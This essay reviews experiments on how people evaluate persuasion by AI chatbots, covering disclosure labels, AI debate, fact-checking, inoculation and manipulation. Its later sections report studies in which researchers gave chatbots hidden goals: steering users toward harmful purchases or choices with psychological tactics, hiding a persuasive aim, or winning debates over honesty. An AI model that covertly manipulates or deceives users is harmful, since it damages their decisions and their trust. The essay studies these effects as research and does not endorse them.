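In a more recent experiment with a plainer label, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a live chatbot that argued for it, mainly using facts and evidence. Participants knew that a campaign for the policy was behind the conversation. The researchers gave everyone the same chatbot and varied only what they told people about it.

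| What people saw | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| An "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label on its own made practically no difference, and the study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. A likely reason is that participants didn't need the label to know they were talking to an AI. At least 98% in every group knew this, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

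In one experiment, telling people a chatbot's purpose roughly halved its persuasive effect. The disclosure quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive goal. Participants who saw the disclosure found the chatbot more manipulative and reported producing more objections to what it said. Discounting a one-sided adviser's facts is reasonable, because the adviser may have left out facts on the other side. But the experiment didn't compare well-supported arguments with poorly supported ones, so people may have resisted the chatbot's good reasons as much as its bad ones.

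One small study found that knowing AI was involved made audiences harder to persuade. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) turned written debates involving language models into audio and played them to three groups of five listeners. Listeners who didn't know that AI was involved changed their position 62% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew that at least one debater was an AI and 35% for those who also knew which. Listeners who knew or suspected that AI was involved were also more critical of its arguments in their comments.

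With five people in each group, one unusually open-minded listener could raise a group's figure by up to 20 percentage points. The result also doesn't show whether the critical listeners judged the arguments well, because people who reject every argument also change their minds less often.

### The case for labelling AI text

Labels have uses besides reducing persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues point out that labels can help people decide what to read and may limit the spread of AI-generated material. Labels also give readers information they need when a claim depends on the author's word. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to an AI.

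But a label that only makes readers warier also leads them to reject good advice. Suppose people accept the supplement claim 80% of the time when a trial supports it and 30% of the time when only Dana does. A label that makes them slightly less ready to accept either, without changing their discernment, might lower these figures to 71% and 20%. Acceptance would fall by almost the same amount for good and bad advice, so if most of the chatbot's advice were well supported, the label would turn readers away from more good advice than bad.

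Labels can also affect how people read unlabelled text. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) discusses earlier findings that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after an explanation of the labelling policy. It also describes an experiment in which telling people that an AI had written an Airbnb profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles.

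Labelling only some AI text could cause a serious problem if readers treat a missing label as a sign of human authorship. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people were worst at spotting fallacies when they thought a human had written the comments. Readers might therefore become more lenient towards unlabelled text, including AI text that was left unlabelled against the rules. This is a guess, because each participant in that experiment saw either the same label on every comment or no labels at all.

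Disclosing a chatbot's purpose seems more useful than a bare AI label, because users usually know they are talking to a machine but may not know what someone has told it to do. Such disclosure depends on the operator's honesty, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that it should be binding and open to audit. They also warn that its effect may wear off as people get used to it. Neither kind of disclosure shows what is wrong with Dana's story.

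### Rating arguments by one's own politics

A prior opinion, like a label, can be a good reason to doubt a claim. Someone with good reason to think the supplement is useless should still be fairly doubtful after reading about one trial, and may reasonably suspect that the chatbot made the trial up. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* distinguishes this rational use of well-founded beliefs from motivated use, in which people protect an opinion because it makes them feel good or is part of their identity. In either case, a prior opinion shouldn't make a trial look like weaker evidence than a testimonial.

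*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, published in *Cognition*. Participants said how much they believed claims about topics such as abortion, and rated the quality of arguments for or against them. The good arguments offered statistics or explained causes, while the bad ones had flaws such as circular reasoning or an appeal to popularity. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but in the first experiment, whether an argument agreed with their beliefs affected ratings about three times as much as its quality did. The pattern held in the second experiment, whether participants stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments.

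In an earlier experiment by the same group, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), 152 Americans rated 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than ones that included evidence against their own conclusion, and 1.45 points higher than ones that relied on endorsement by a well-known person or organisation. Each step on the seven-point belief scale changed an argument's rating by about a third of a point, or 1.95 points from one end of the scale to the other, so belief affected ratings more than quality did.

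That comparison is between the most extreme believers and disbelievers, and most people are somewhere in between. By these averages, someone completely convinced of a claim would rate a bad argument for their own side, an appeal to authority, about half a point above a good argument for the other side. Someone only one step from the middle would rate the good argument about 0.8 points higher.

Prior opinions also didn't detectably change how well people distinguished good arguments from bad ones. Partisans gave higher ratings to every kind of argument for their own side, but still preferred the good ones. Like the ChatGPT label on the emails, their opinions mostly affected how readily they accepted an argument.

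Readers were right to be unimpressed by the endorsements. One argument for legal abortion relied on the support of Joe Biden, then the US president, which is little evidence that abortion should be legal. People can apparently recognise a poor use of authority when the text makes it obvious, even though labelling a text "human" can make them miss bad reasoning.

The clearest sign of bias comes from the third experiment in the *Cognition* paper, which again included arguments with conflicting evidence. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of these arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. The evidence can't explain this preference, because it was the same in both versions. Some participants may have taken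 "quality" to include whether the conclusion was true, which would make their ratings more reasonable but no better as a guide to how well the evidence supported the conclusion.

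## Checking, questioning and opposing arguments as aids to judgement

Readers who know that a human label or their own politics can distort their judgement still have to judge each message. They can look for an opposing argument, check the claim elsewhere or question the reasoning. Each of these helps only if it makes them more discerning rather than just more doubtful.

Most experiments on such aids report accuracy, meaning the share of questions people get right. Accuracy depends on people's discernment and on how often their adviser is right. The table shows how three imaginary readers would score on questions with two possible answers, where rejecting the chatbot's answer means choosing the other one. The discerning reader accepts 80% of the chatbot's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones.

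| | Chatbot right 50% of the time | Right 75% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Rejects everything | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Discerning reader | 75% | 77.5% | 79.5% |

When the chatbot is wrong half the time, a discerning reader judges its answers correctly 25 percentage points more often than someone who believes everything. When the chatbot is nearly always right, the discerning reader does worse, because they reject a fifth of its many right answers. Accepting its answers more readily would help, but they could still hardly beat blind trust. The same aid can therefore look excellent in an experiment where the AI is wrong half the time, and useless in one where it is fairly reliable.

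### How a debate could expose a bad argument

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes this as a way to train AI. The systems learn to win debates, in the hope that the most convincing case will be the true one. A debate might also help someone who only wants to know what to believe.

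Suppose one AI tells the poor sleeper that the supplement works, and cites Dana. Its opponent replies that Dana would probably have slept better anyway. The first AI offers 20 more satisfied users. The opponent points out that the company picked them, and asks how many users noticed nothing. The poor sleeper might never have thought of either objection but can see that both are good. An opponent who mentioned the tutorials would have given the same help to the students at Nijmegen who overlooked them.

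Opposing arguments help a judge only if false claims are harder to defend against criticism than true ones, and if the judge can follow the criticism. Irving and Askell informally tested the first condition with a game in which two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and one of them lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew on the image and, at the end, one pixel revealed by each player. The honest player usually won by narrowing the disagreement to ever smaller areas until a pixel could settle it. But the liar may have lost partly because people are bad at inventing details quickly, and Irving and Askell doubted the result would carry over to an AI that can lie fluently.

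The second condition failed in a debate the researchers held about theoretical computer science. The lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater did not know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next debate, they let the judge ask questions.

A judge also needs something to check. If two debaters have seen the result of a coin toss and the judge hasn't, their arguments won help the judge work out how it landed. A similar problem arises when one AI cites an invented trial and the other says it doesn't exist. Unless the judge can search for the trial, the judge has only two contradictory assertions.

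Irving and Askell conjecture that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers than they could alone, because these judges would adjust once someone pointed out their biases. Judges below the threshold would reach worse answers, because a skilled debater would win by appealing to their biases. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition. The range of ability between harm and help could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it.

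### Judges with strong opinions about COVID-19

One experiment tested debate on claims that people already had strong opinions about. American adults judged whether statements about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. The researchers recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream scientific views and sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Judges gave an answer and their confidence in it, went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser, and then answered again. The single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side. The researchers instructed the AI to put winning ahead of honesty, and it could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

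Judges were correct about 70% of the time after a debate, 10.0 percentage points more often than after hearing a single adviser. The advantage was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. The sceptics' gain was not statistically significant. However, the difference between the two groups was not significant either (p = 0.13), so these results are not enough to conclude that debate works less well for sceptics.

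Debate also made people's confidence more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gives and the actual outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Judges started at about 0.27 in both formats. Their score improved to 0.23 after debate but worsened to 0.34 after talking to a single AI adviser that was as likely to be wrong as right. With that adviser, they would have scored better by ignoring the conversation and answering "50%" every time.

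The comparison has a serious weakness because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two formats. All 68 judges first worked with a single adviser. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group with more practice, which could account for some of the 10 points. Brier scores before each conversation were almost the same in both formats, but careful people may still get more out of an argument.

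For claims about climate change, debate's advantage was only 3.8 points, perhaps partly because of the mix of claims. The COVID-19 claims were balanced between true and false, whereas about four in five of the climate claims that the researchers collected were true. If the human judges saw a similar mix, a judge who always answered "true" would have scored about 80% in either format, leaving much less room for debate to improve accuracy.

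It is also unclear whether the judges were responding to better reasoning. Two AI models searched the transcripts for persuasive strategies. Both detected conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates, compared with roughly half of the single-adviser conversations. They detected a speaker pointing out an inconsistency or fallacy in only 7% or 8% of the debates. The debates mostly gave judges more facts for the other side and seldom showed them why an argument failed.

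### When debate adds little

Debate's most encouraging results came from earlier experiments on reading comprehension. Judges answered questions about a passage they couldn't see, while the debaters could read and quote from it. In one version with human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the wider evidence as mixed. Better results tend to come from settings like this one, where the debaters can bring out evidence the judge lacks and the single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Some experiments find small effects or none when judges can see the whole problem themselves. This matters for Dana's story because the poor sleeper can already see the whole problem and lacks only the objection.

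Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested a simplified form of debate. They gave 192 people difficult two-option questions and let them chat with GPT-3.5, an old model that got 75% of the questions right by itself. People who only chatted with it scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. People who also read one AI-written argument for each answer scored 73%, which was not detectably different from the model's own score.

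Neither side in these one-turn debates could attack the other's argument, which is how debate is supposed to help the judge, so they are weak evidence against full debates. The more important difference from the COVID-19 experiment may be the baseline. Judges who ignored both arguments and copied GPT-3.5 would have scored 75%, whereas judges who copied the single adviser in the COVID-19 experiment would have scored about 50%. According to Recchia and colleagues, no published test with human judges had yet shown a method of this kind beating a leading model that simply gives its own best answer.

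They recommend that model as the standard for future experiments. It is the right one for someone who already has a good chatbot and is deciding whether an opposing argument is worth reading. An adviser that is wrong half the time is more relevant to someone who suspects that a company has told the chatbot what to sell.

### Who checks, and what checking achieves

People could also look the claim up. In the health-assistant experiment, a one-click check made people doubt false claims, but few ChatGPT users glanced at where its citations led. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, written in a warm or neutral style. Three of the six answers were wrong. People could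 check an answer by questioning the chatbot further, searching the web or using any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

Most people either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. For all six questions, 82 people visited at least one website that wasn't an AI tool, while 63 never visited one and 54 checked only some answers. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to check. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it.

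The table shows how several characteristics were related to people's chance of answering correctly. Each figure is the change in the log-odds of a correct answer for each standard deviation increase in the characteristic, so a positive figure means more correct answers.

| | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | +0.54 | −0.37 |
| Familiarity with the topic | +0.35 | −0.45 |
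| Thinking the question was too hard for the chatbot | −1.55 | +0.91 |
| Familiarity with AI terms | −0.15 (not significant) | +0.41 |

The first three characteristics are each linked to better judgements in one column and worse judgements in the other, which is consistent with a difference in readiness to accept answers. For example, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones. Only familiarity with AI terms was linked to catching more mistakes without clearly worse judgements of right answers. This is closer to discernment, but it is a correlation, and it narrowly missed statistical significance across all the answers combined.

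The chatbot's warmth seems to have worked like trust, making people more willing to agree with it whether or not it was right. It roughly doubled people's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, which is the danger Yazan and colleagues emphasise. It also raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much, although that increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

The number of ordinary websites people visited didn't predict their accuracy, but visiting other AI tools predicted higher accuracy, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using such tools to check answers. However, their further analysis found that although people who generally used other AI tools did better than people who didn't, a given person did no better on the questions where they used them more than usual. Something else about these people may explain why they did better, although six questions per person is limited evidence.

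The choice of questions also partly explains the disappointing result for web search. The researchers looked for questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who searched would often have found the same mistake. The experiment therefore tested checking where it is unusually difficult, and provides little evidence about looking up a well-documented fact.

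When participants explained how they had decided what to believe, they most often mentioned agreement between sources. This is a good rule if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose a website's recommendation of the supplement has a likelihood ratio of 3. Reading it should raise the poor sleeper's belief from 0.30 to 0.56, and reading a second, independent recommendation with the same ratio should raise it to 0.79. If the second website copied the first, belief should stay at 0.56. A chatbot that searches the web may have taken its answer from the same page that someone later uses to check it.

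### Searching and finding nothing wrong

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in Britain to work through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, people said how likely each answer was, saw GPT-4's answer and an explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

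After their research, people who had no further help were right 74% of the time, no better than if they had agreed with GPT-4 every time. They had each spent about 16 hours, at 20 minutes a question. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though they moved further towards its right answers than its wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what people already believe. Several participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and so had become surer that it was right.

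Becoming more confident in an answer after looking for a mistake and finding none is reasonable up to a point, like trusting a drug after fifty studies have found no side effects. Suppose someone thinks GPT-4 has a 75% chance of being right, and would catch a mistake 80% of the time. Finding nothing should raise their confidence to 94%. A layperson who spends 20 minutes on a surgical question might catch a mistake only 20% of the time, so finding nothing should raise their confidence only to 79%. Some increase in confidence was therefore reasonable even when GPT-4 was wrong, but it is an error to become as confident after a weak search as after a strong one.

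The poor sleeper could easily do the same. If they find no criticism of the supplement after an hour of reading, the reason may be only that nobody has studied it.

### Asking questions instead of giving answers

An AI can also prompt people to examine an argument without telling them what to conclude. In 2023, Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some received an AI's explanation of whether the reasoning held up, some received the same point as a question, and others received no help. For Dana, the question might be "If one person slept well after taking it, does it follow that it will help you?" People who received questions were better at recognising logically flawed statements than the other two groups, even though the AI's explanations were always correct.

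Questions may have helped more than explanations because they make readers look for the missing warrant themselves, whereas readers can accept or reject an explanation without thinking about it. But a question like "does it follow?" also suggests that something is wrong, so a fair test must ask the same kind of question about sound arguments and check whether people start rejecting those too. The AI was also always right about which arguments were flawed, and no real chatbot is.

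Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic version. Half of their freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its own answer. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the first 67 participants, those given the questions did significantly worse, but this didn't happen in the second wave.

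Both groups' confidence shifted equally towards GPT-4's answers when they were wrong, but the group given the questions shifted less when the answers were right. The questions therefore did not protect people against errors and made them a little more doubtful of correct answers.

The quality of the questions was part of the problem. For the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought on average only 39% of its questions would steer a non-expert towards the truth. The figure was 55% even for the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A model that can't identify its own mistakes is poorly equipped to write questions that lead someone else to them. Newer models might write better questions, but the same improvements might also leave fewer mistakes that are easy to find.

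The two experiments also required different kinds of thinking. In the first, the statement contained everything people needed and the AI directed them to it, while in the second they had to learn some surgery. Questions like those in the first experiment seem better suited to Dana's story than to checking whether a trial was real.

People can also question a chatbot themselves. In a 2022 experiment, people who talked with an AI about difficult questions did better than either people or the AI alone, and many reported that they had cross-examined it. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none.

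This needn't mean that questioning an AI does harm, because people probably ask more when a question is hard. But it does suggest that the original success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the AI's. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions in a two-option quiz and guesses the rest, which gives them 70%. The AI is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person accepts the AI's answers instead of guessing, together they score 76%, though the person hasn't caught a single mistake on the questions they didn't know. Their advantage over the AI alone shrinks as the AI improves, and disappears once the AI knows everything that the person knows.

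### Whether people can learn to judge better

One of the researchers behind the reading experiment with human debaters later said that more careful judges could have avoided many of the errors in the debates. Two members of the team judged 36 of these debates and got every one right. With the 84% accuracy that judges averaged, they would have done this by luck only about once in 500 times. They knew the format very well, so practice may have helped, but they may also have been unusually good to begin with.

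*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* asks whether training could turn ordinary people into such judges, and cites forecasting as grounds for some hope. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals for years. Brief training in probability still improved forecasters' accuracy one or two years later. But forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, which people judging a chatbot's argument often don't. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers.

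Irving and Askell suggest testing argument mapping, among other methods. A mapper draws an argument as a diagram, with the claim at the top, the reasons beneath it and lines showing which reason supports what. A map of the enthusiastic message about Dana would leave out "You're going to love this!", and a careful mapper would have to write down the unstated rule that what worked for one person will work for others. The method therefore targets the flaw that the Nijmegen students missed. It would not reveal that a trial was invented, because an invented trial can be mapped as neatly as a real one.

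Teaching people to recognise fallacies may lead them to reject sound arguments that resemble fallacies. A student who learns that "nobody has found any evidence against it" is a fallacy may then reject the fifty studies that found no side effects. People can also find an argument weak without being able to name its flaw, as they did with the emotionally worded fallacies, so a test that asks them to name fallacies could miss the more important skill of recognising weak arguments.

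Any training also has to carry over to new subjects. Irving and Askell note that expertise often doesn't, but think that skill in evaluating arguments might. They consider this essential for debate, which is meant to help with questions whose answers nobody can check. Researchers would have to train and select judges on questions with known answers, and hope that the same people still judge well when the answers are unknown.

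Groups might judge better than individuals. If 11 people each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right 92% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 25% of the time, so voting makes a group less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong. People who have all read the same AI's answer are also unlikely to make independent mistakes. The freelancers worked separately, but they became more confident in the same wrong answers after doing research, and a vote among them could well have confirmed those mistakes.

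## Resisting manipulative persuasion

Checking a claim or questioning an argument works best when the persuader offers reasons. Manipulation works instead by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. A chatbot manipulates its readers if it invents a trial of 400 poor sleepers or frightens them into buying something without thinking. People could protect themselves by refusing to believe anything a chatbot tells them, but they would also lose its good advice.

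### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An AI's output is manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, want or do by exploiting their biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways that are likely to damage their ability to decide for themselves. This definition doesn't require proof that the AI intended to manipulate anyone, which makes it easier to apply to chatbots whose behavior comes from training on people's ratings.

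El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. A person can end up better off after being manipulated, or cause harm by acting on honest reasons. In their example of the second case, someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

A chatbot can use a true but frightening fact to persuade someone rationally or to manipulate them. Suppose it tells someone who sleeps badly how many more car crashes short sleepers have. This is rational persuasion if the aim is to talk them out of driving to work tomorrow, but manipulation if the chatbot is using their fear to rush them into buying a sleep supplement.

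Flattery before good advice is harder to classify. A chatbot might say, "You're obviously a careful person, so ask a pharmacist whether this is safe with your other medication." The advice is sound, but the compliment is no reason to follow it. If the reader would have asked the pharmacist anyway, the compliment was just politeness. If they would have ignored the advice without it, the chatbot influenced them by something other than a reason, although they are better off. Months of such compliments might damage a reader's ability to decide, though a single one hardly does.

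Selective truths can mislead as badly as lies. Suppose five equally good trials tested the supplement and only one found a benefit. On the figures used earlier, a positive trial has a likelihood ratio of 32 and a negative one about 0.2. A reader who starts at 0.30 should rise to 0.93 after hearing about only the positive trial, but fall to 0.02 after hearing about all five. The chatbot can produce that difference without saying anything false. The definition covers this case only if leaving out four trials counts as misrepresenting the evidence, which it surely should. But every answer leaves something out, so a sensible test is whether the missing facts would have changed what the reader ought to believe.

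Another approach to identifying manipulation starts with how the influenced person feels. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a manipulated person feels "played" and later can't understand their own motivations. For example, someone might find six bottles of a supplement in the cupboard and wonder why they bought them. This approach is less helpful for people who never notice they were manipulated. El-Sayed and colleagues also admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice, since a fitness coach may cite solid research on exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

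AI developers have also written rules about persuasion. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant, and prohibits techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. This is close to the account by El-Sayed and colleagues, and leads to the same conclusion about the car crashes. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, forbid a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own. They list concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering, so they apply more directly to the four missing trials. However, written rules are weak evidence of what models do. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories when researchers told it to argue for them.

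### Why resistance is not the same as good judgement

People resist a message if it doesn't change their minds. Someone who rejects every message would therefore get the highest score in an experiment that measures only resistance, despite having no discernment.

Discerning people can even look gullible if they are judged only by how well they resist persuasion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, reanalysed data from 623 people in an earlier experiment, some of whom had talked to a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. The chatbot reduced belief more among people who thought that beliefs should change in response to evidence, by about 3.7 extra points for each standard deviation on a scale of such open-mindedness. A test of resistance would have ranked these people below less open-minded ones. Participants filled in the scale about 12 days after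 the conversation, so changing their minds could have led them to describe themselves as open-minded. That seems unlikely, because people who had talked to a chatbot about something else scored about the same.

### Experiments with AI told to manipulate

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three imaginary dilemmas, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as conflicts with other people. Each dilemma had one best option and three harmful ones, such as an excessive purchase or self-blame. People rated the options, discussed them with one of three AIs and rated them again. The first AI had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a harmful option, and the third had such a goal plus a set of established psychological tactics.

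| | Helpful AI | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Purchases: found the AI helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
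| Purchases: mentioned signs of ulterior motives | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the rate of harmful purchases with the helpful AI as 35.8% instead of 28.3%, but the gap is large with either figure. The extra tactics had no detectable effect on how often people switched to harmful options. These tactics may have made the AI's motives easier to notice, but nearly four in five people found it helpful.

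People tended to follow whichever AI they were given, which looks more like readiness to accept advice than discernment. Ignoring every AI would have prevented the harmful switches, but also the improvements that the helpful AI produced in around 30% of cases.

The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from manipulation. The helpful AI steered people towards the best option and the others steered them away from it, so the gap combines the benefit of a good adviser with the harm of a bad one. The experiment had no group that decided without an AI, and none in which an AI argued openly for a harmful option. Each of the six groups had only about 39 people, and they had nothing real at stake. But the researchers also excluded people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, and these people could be easier to manipulate.

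*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project at Google DeepMind, comes closer to isolating manipulative tactics. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, investments or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave the other version the same goal without that instruction, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

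In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions, and both did better than the cards. In the investment studies, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing preferences, but it didn't detectably reverse more of them or lead more people to stake money. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States.

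Some tactics may even have put people off. In the policy studies, people were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

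The health studies put participants in much the same position as the poor sleeper. People chose a concern, such as sleep, and compared two fictitious supplements, one more effective but with a higher risk of side effects. The control cards showed testimonials like Dana's, supposedly from a focus group. The AI without the tactics strengthened people's preferences less often than these testimonials did. The version told to manipulate reversed more preferences than the testimonials or the other AI. But neither version made people detectably more willing than the cards did to give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement.

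Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have been unusually appealing. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. The researchers had made up both supplements and all the evidence, so there was no right answer and the studies couldn't measure discernment.

In both sets of experiments, an AI with a hidden goal often influenced people about as much without special tactics as with them. Someone who learned to watch for guilt trips and false urgency could therefore fail to notice an ordinary-sounding AI adviser steering them toward the wrong supplement.

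### Arguing back

People can resist a persuasive message by counter-arguing, which means producing objections, aloud or in their heads, as they receive it. This is easier in a conversation than with an advert, because the listener can reply. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on whether people counter-argue in conversation. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who argued against their view. Researchers told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, but an AI wrote all the partner's replies.

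People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many explained that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed. Those who thought they were talking to an AI apparently saw little point in arguing with it.

Since the researchers varied only what people believed about their partner, that belief must have caused the difference in persuasion. It is less certain that the belief worked by changing how much people counter-argued, because people who find a case convincing also have less reason to argue with it. The experiments also can't show whether people who argued more judged the reasons any better, because the topic was the best time of day to exercise, which has no right answer.

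Other results are not fully consistent with these. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, an AI label had no detectable effect on persuasion, perhaps because people read a single message rather than having a conversation. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Tomaino's, as the rest of its title indicates: "Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI". People may go along with an AI on matters of taste but distrust it about their health.

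Encouraging people to argue with an AI may not make them harder to persuade, because objecting gives the AI a chance to provide good answers if it has them. In one version of the *Just the Facts* experiments, Costello and colleagues presented the conversation as a debate. Participants' belief in their conspiracy theories fell by 11.9 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary version.

### When resistance protects a false belief

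In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their analysis of transcripts from DebunkBot, a chatbot that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories in a 2024 experiment. Belief fell on average, but some people didn't change their minds, and resistance played a central role among those most invested in their theories.

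Many of the quoted objections were about the chatbot rather than its evidence. Some people treated it as a gullible person. One complained that it took "anything that is written out or told to you as the truth", and another thought it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Others dismissed it as a machine or said that liberals had programmed it.

One participant wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Tomaino thinks a similar attitude makes people easier to persuade, but here it was a reason to stop listening. The difference may be how much people cared about the topic. Someone with a mild preference for morning exercise can concede the point, while someone whose worldview is at stake may prefer to end the conversation.

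Models do sometimes repeat false claims that sound official, so there is some basis for calling a chatbot gullible. But the objection applies equally to everything the chatbot says. A reader who relies on this objection will reject a real document as readily as a forged one, and so will keep whatever belief they started with. In these conversations, that belief was usually a conspiracy theory.

Wardle and colleagues worry that the angriest participants may have left with their beliefs strengthened. This is possible, but they acknowledge that the evidence for such backfire effects is contested. Their examples show which kinds of resistance occurred, but not how common each was.

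### How inoculation works

Inoculation means teaching people about a misleading technique before they meet it, so that they recognise and resist it. The name comes from vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened form of a disease. For testimonials like Dana's, it might go like this:

1. Warn people that someone may try to mislead them. "Adverts for remedies often rely on one satisfied customer."
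2. Show them a harmless example. "My uncle wore a copper hat, and his cold was gone within a week."
3. Explain the flaw. Most colds are gone within a week or so anyway, so the hat probably did nothing.
4. Let them practise on new examples, including some sound arguments.

A reader who later hears about Dana might remember the copper hat and ask whether she would have slept better anyway, which the Nijmegen students failed to ask. The lesson wouldn't help with an invented trial, which has no flaw that a reader could recognise from the message.

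The fourth step needs to include sound arguments because otherwise people can do well by rejecting everything. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short videos about five manipulation techniques, including emotionally manipulative language, false dilemmas and personal attacks. In seven studies with nearly 30,000 people, those who watched the videos became better at recognising the techniques. In one study, the videos ran as YouTube adverts, and viewers did about 5 percentage points better on a single test question asked within a day.

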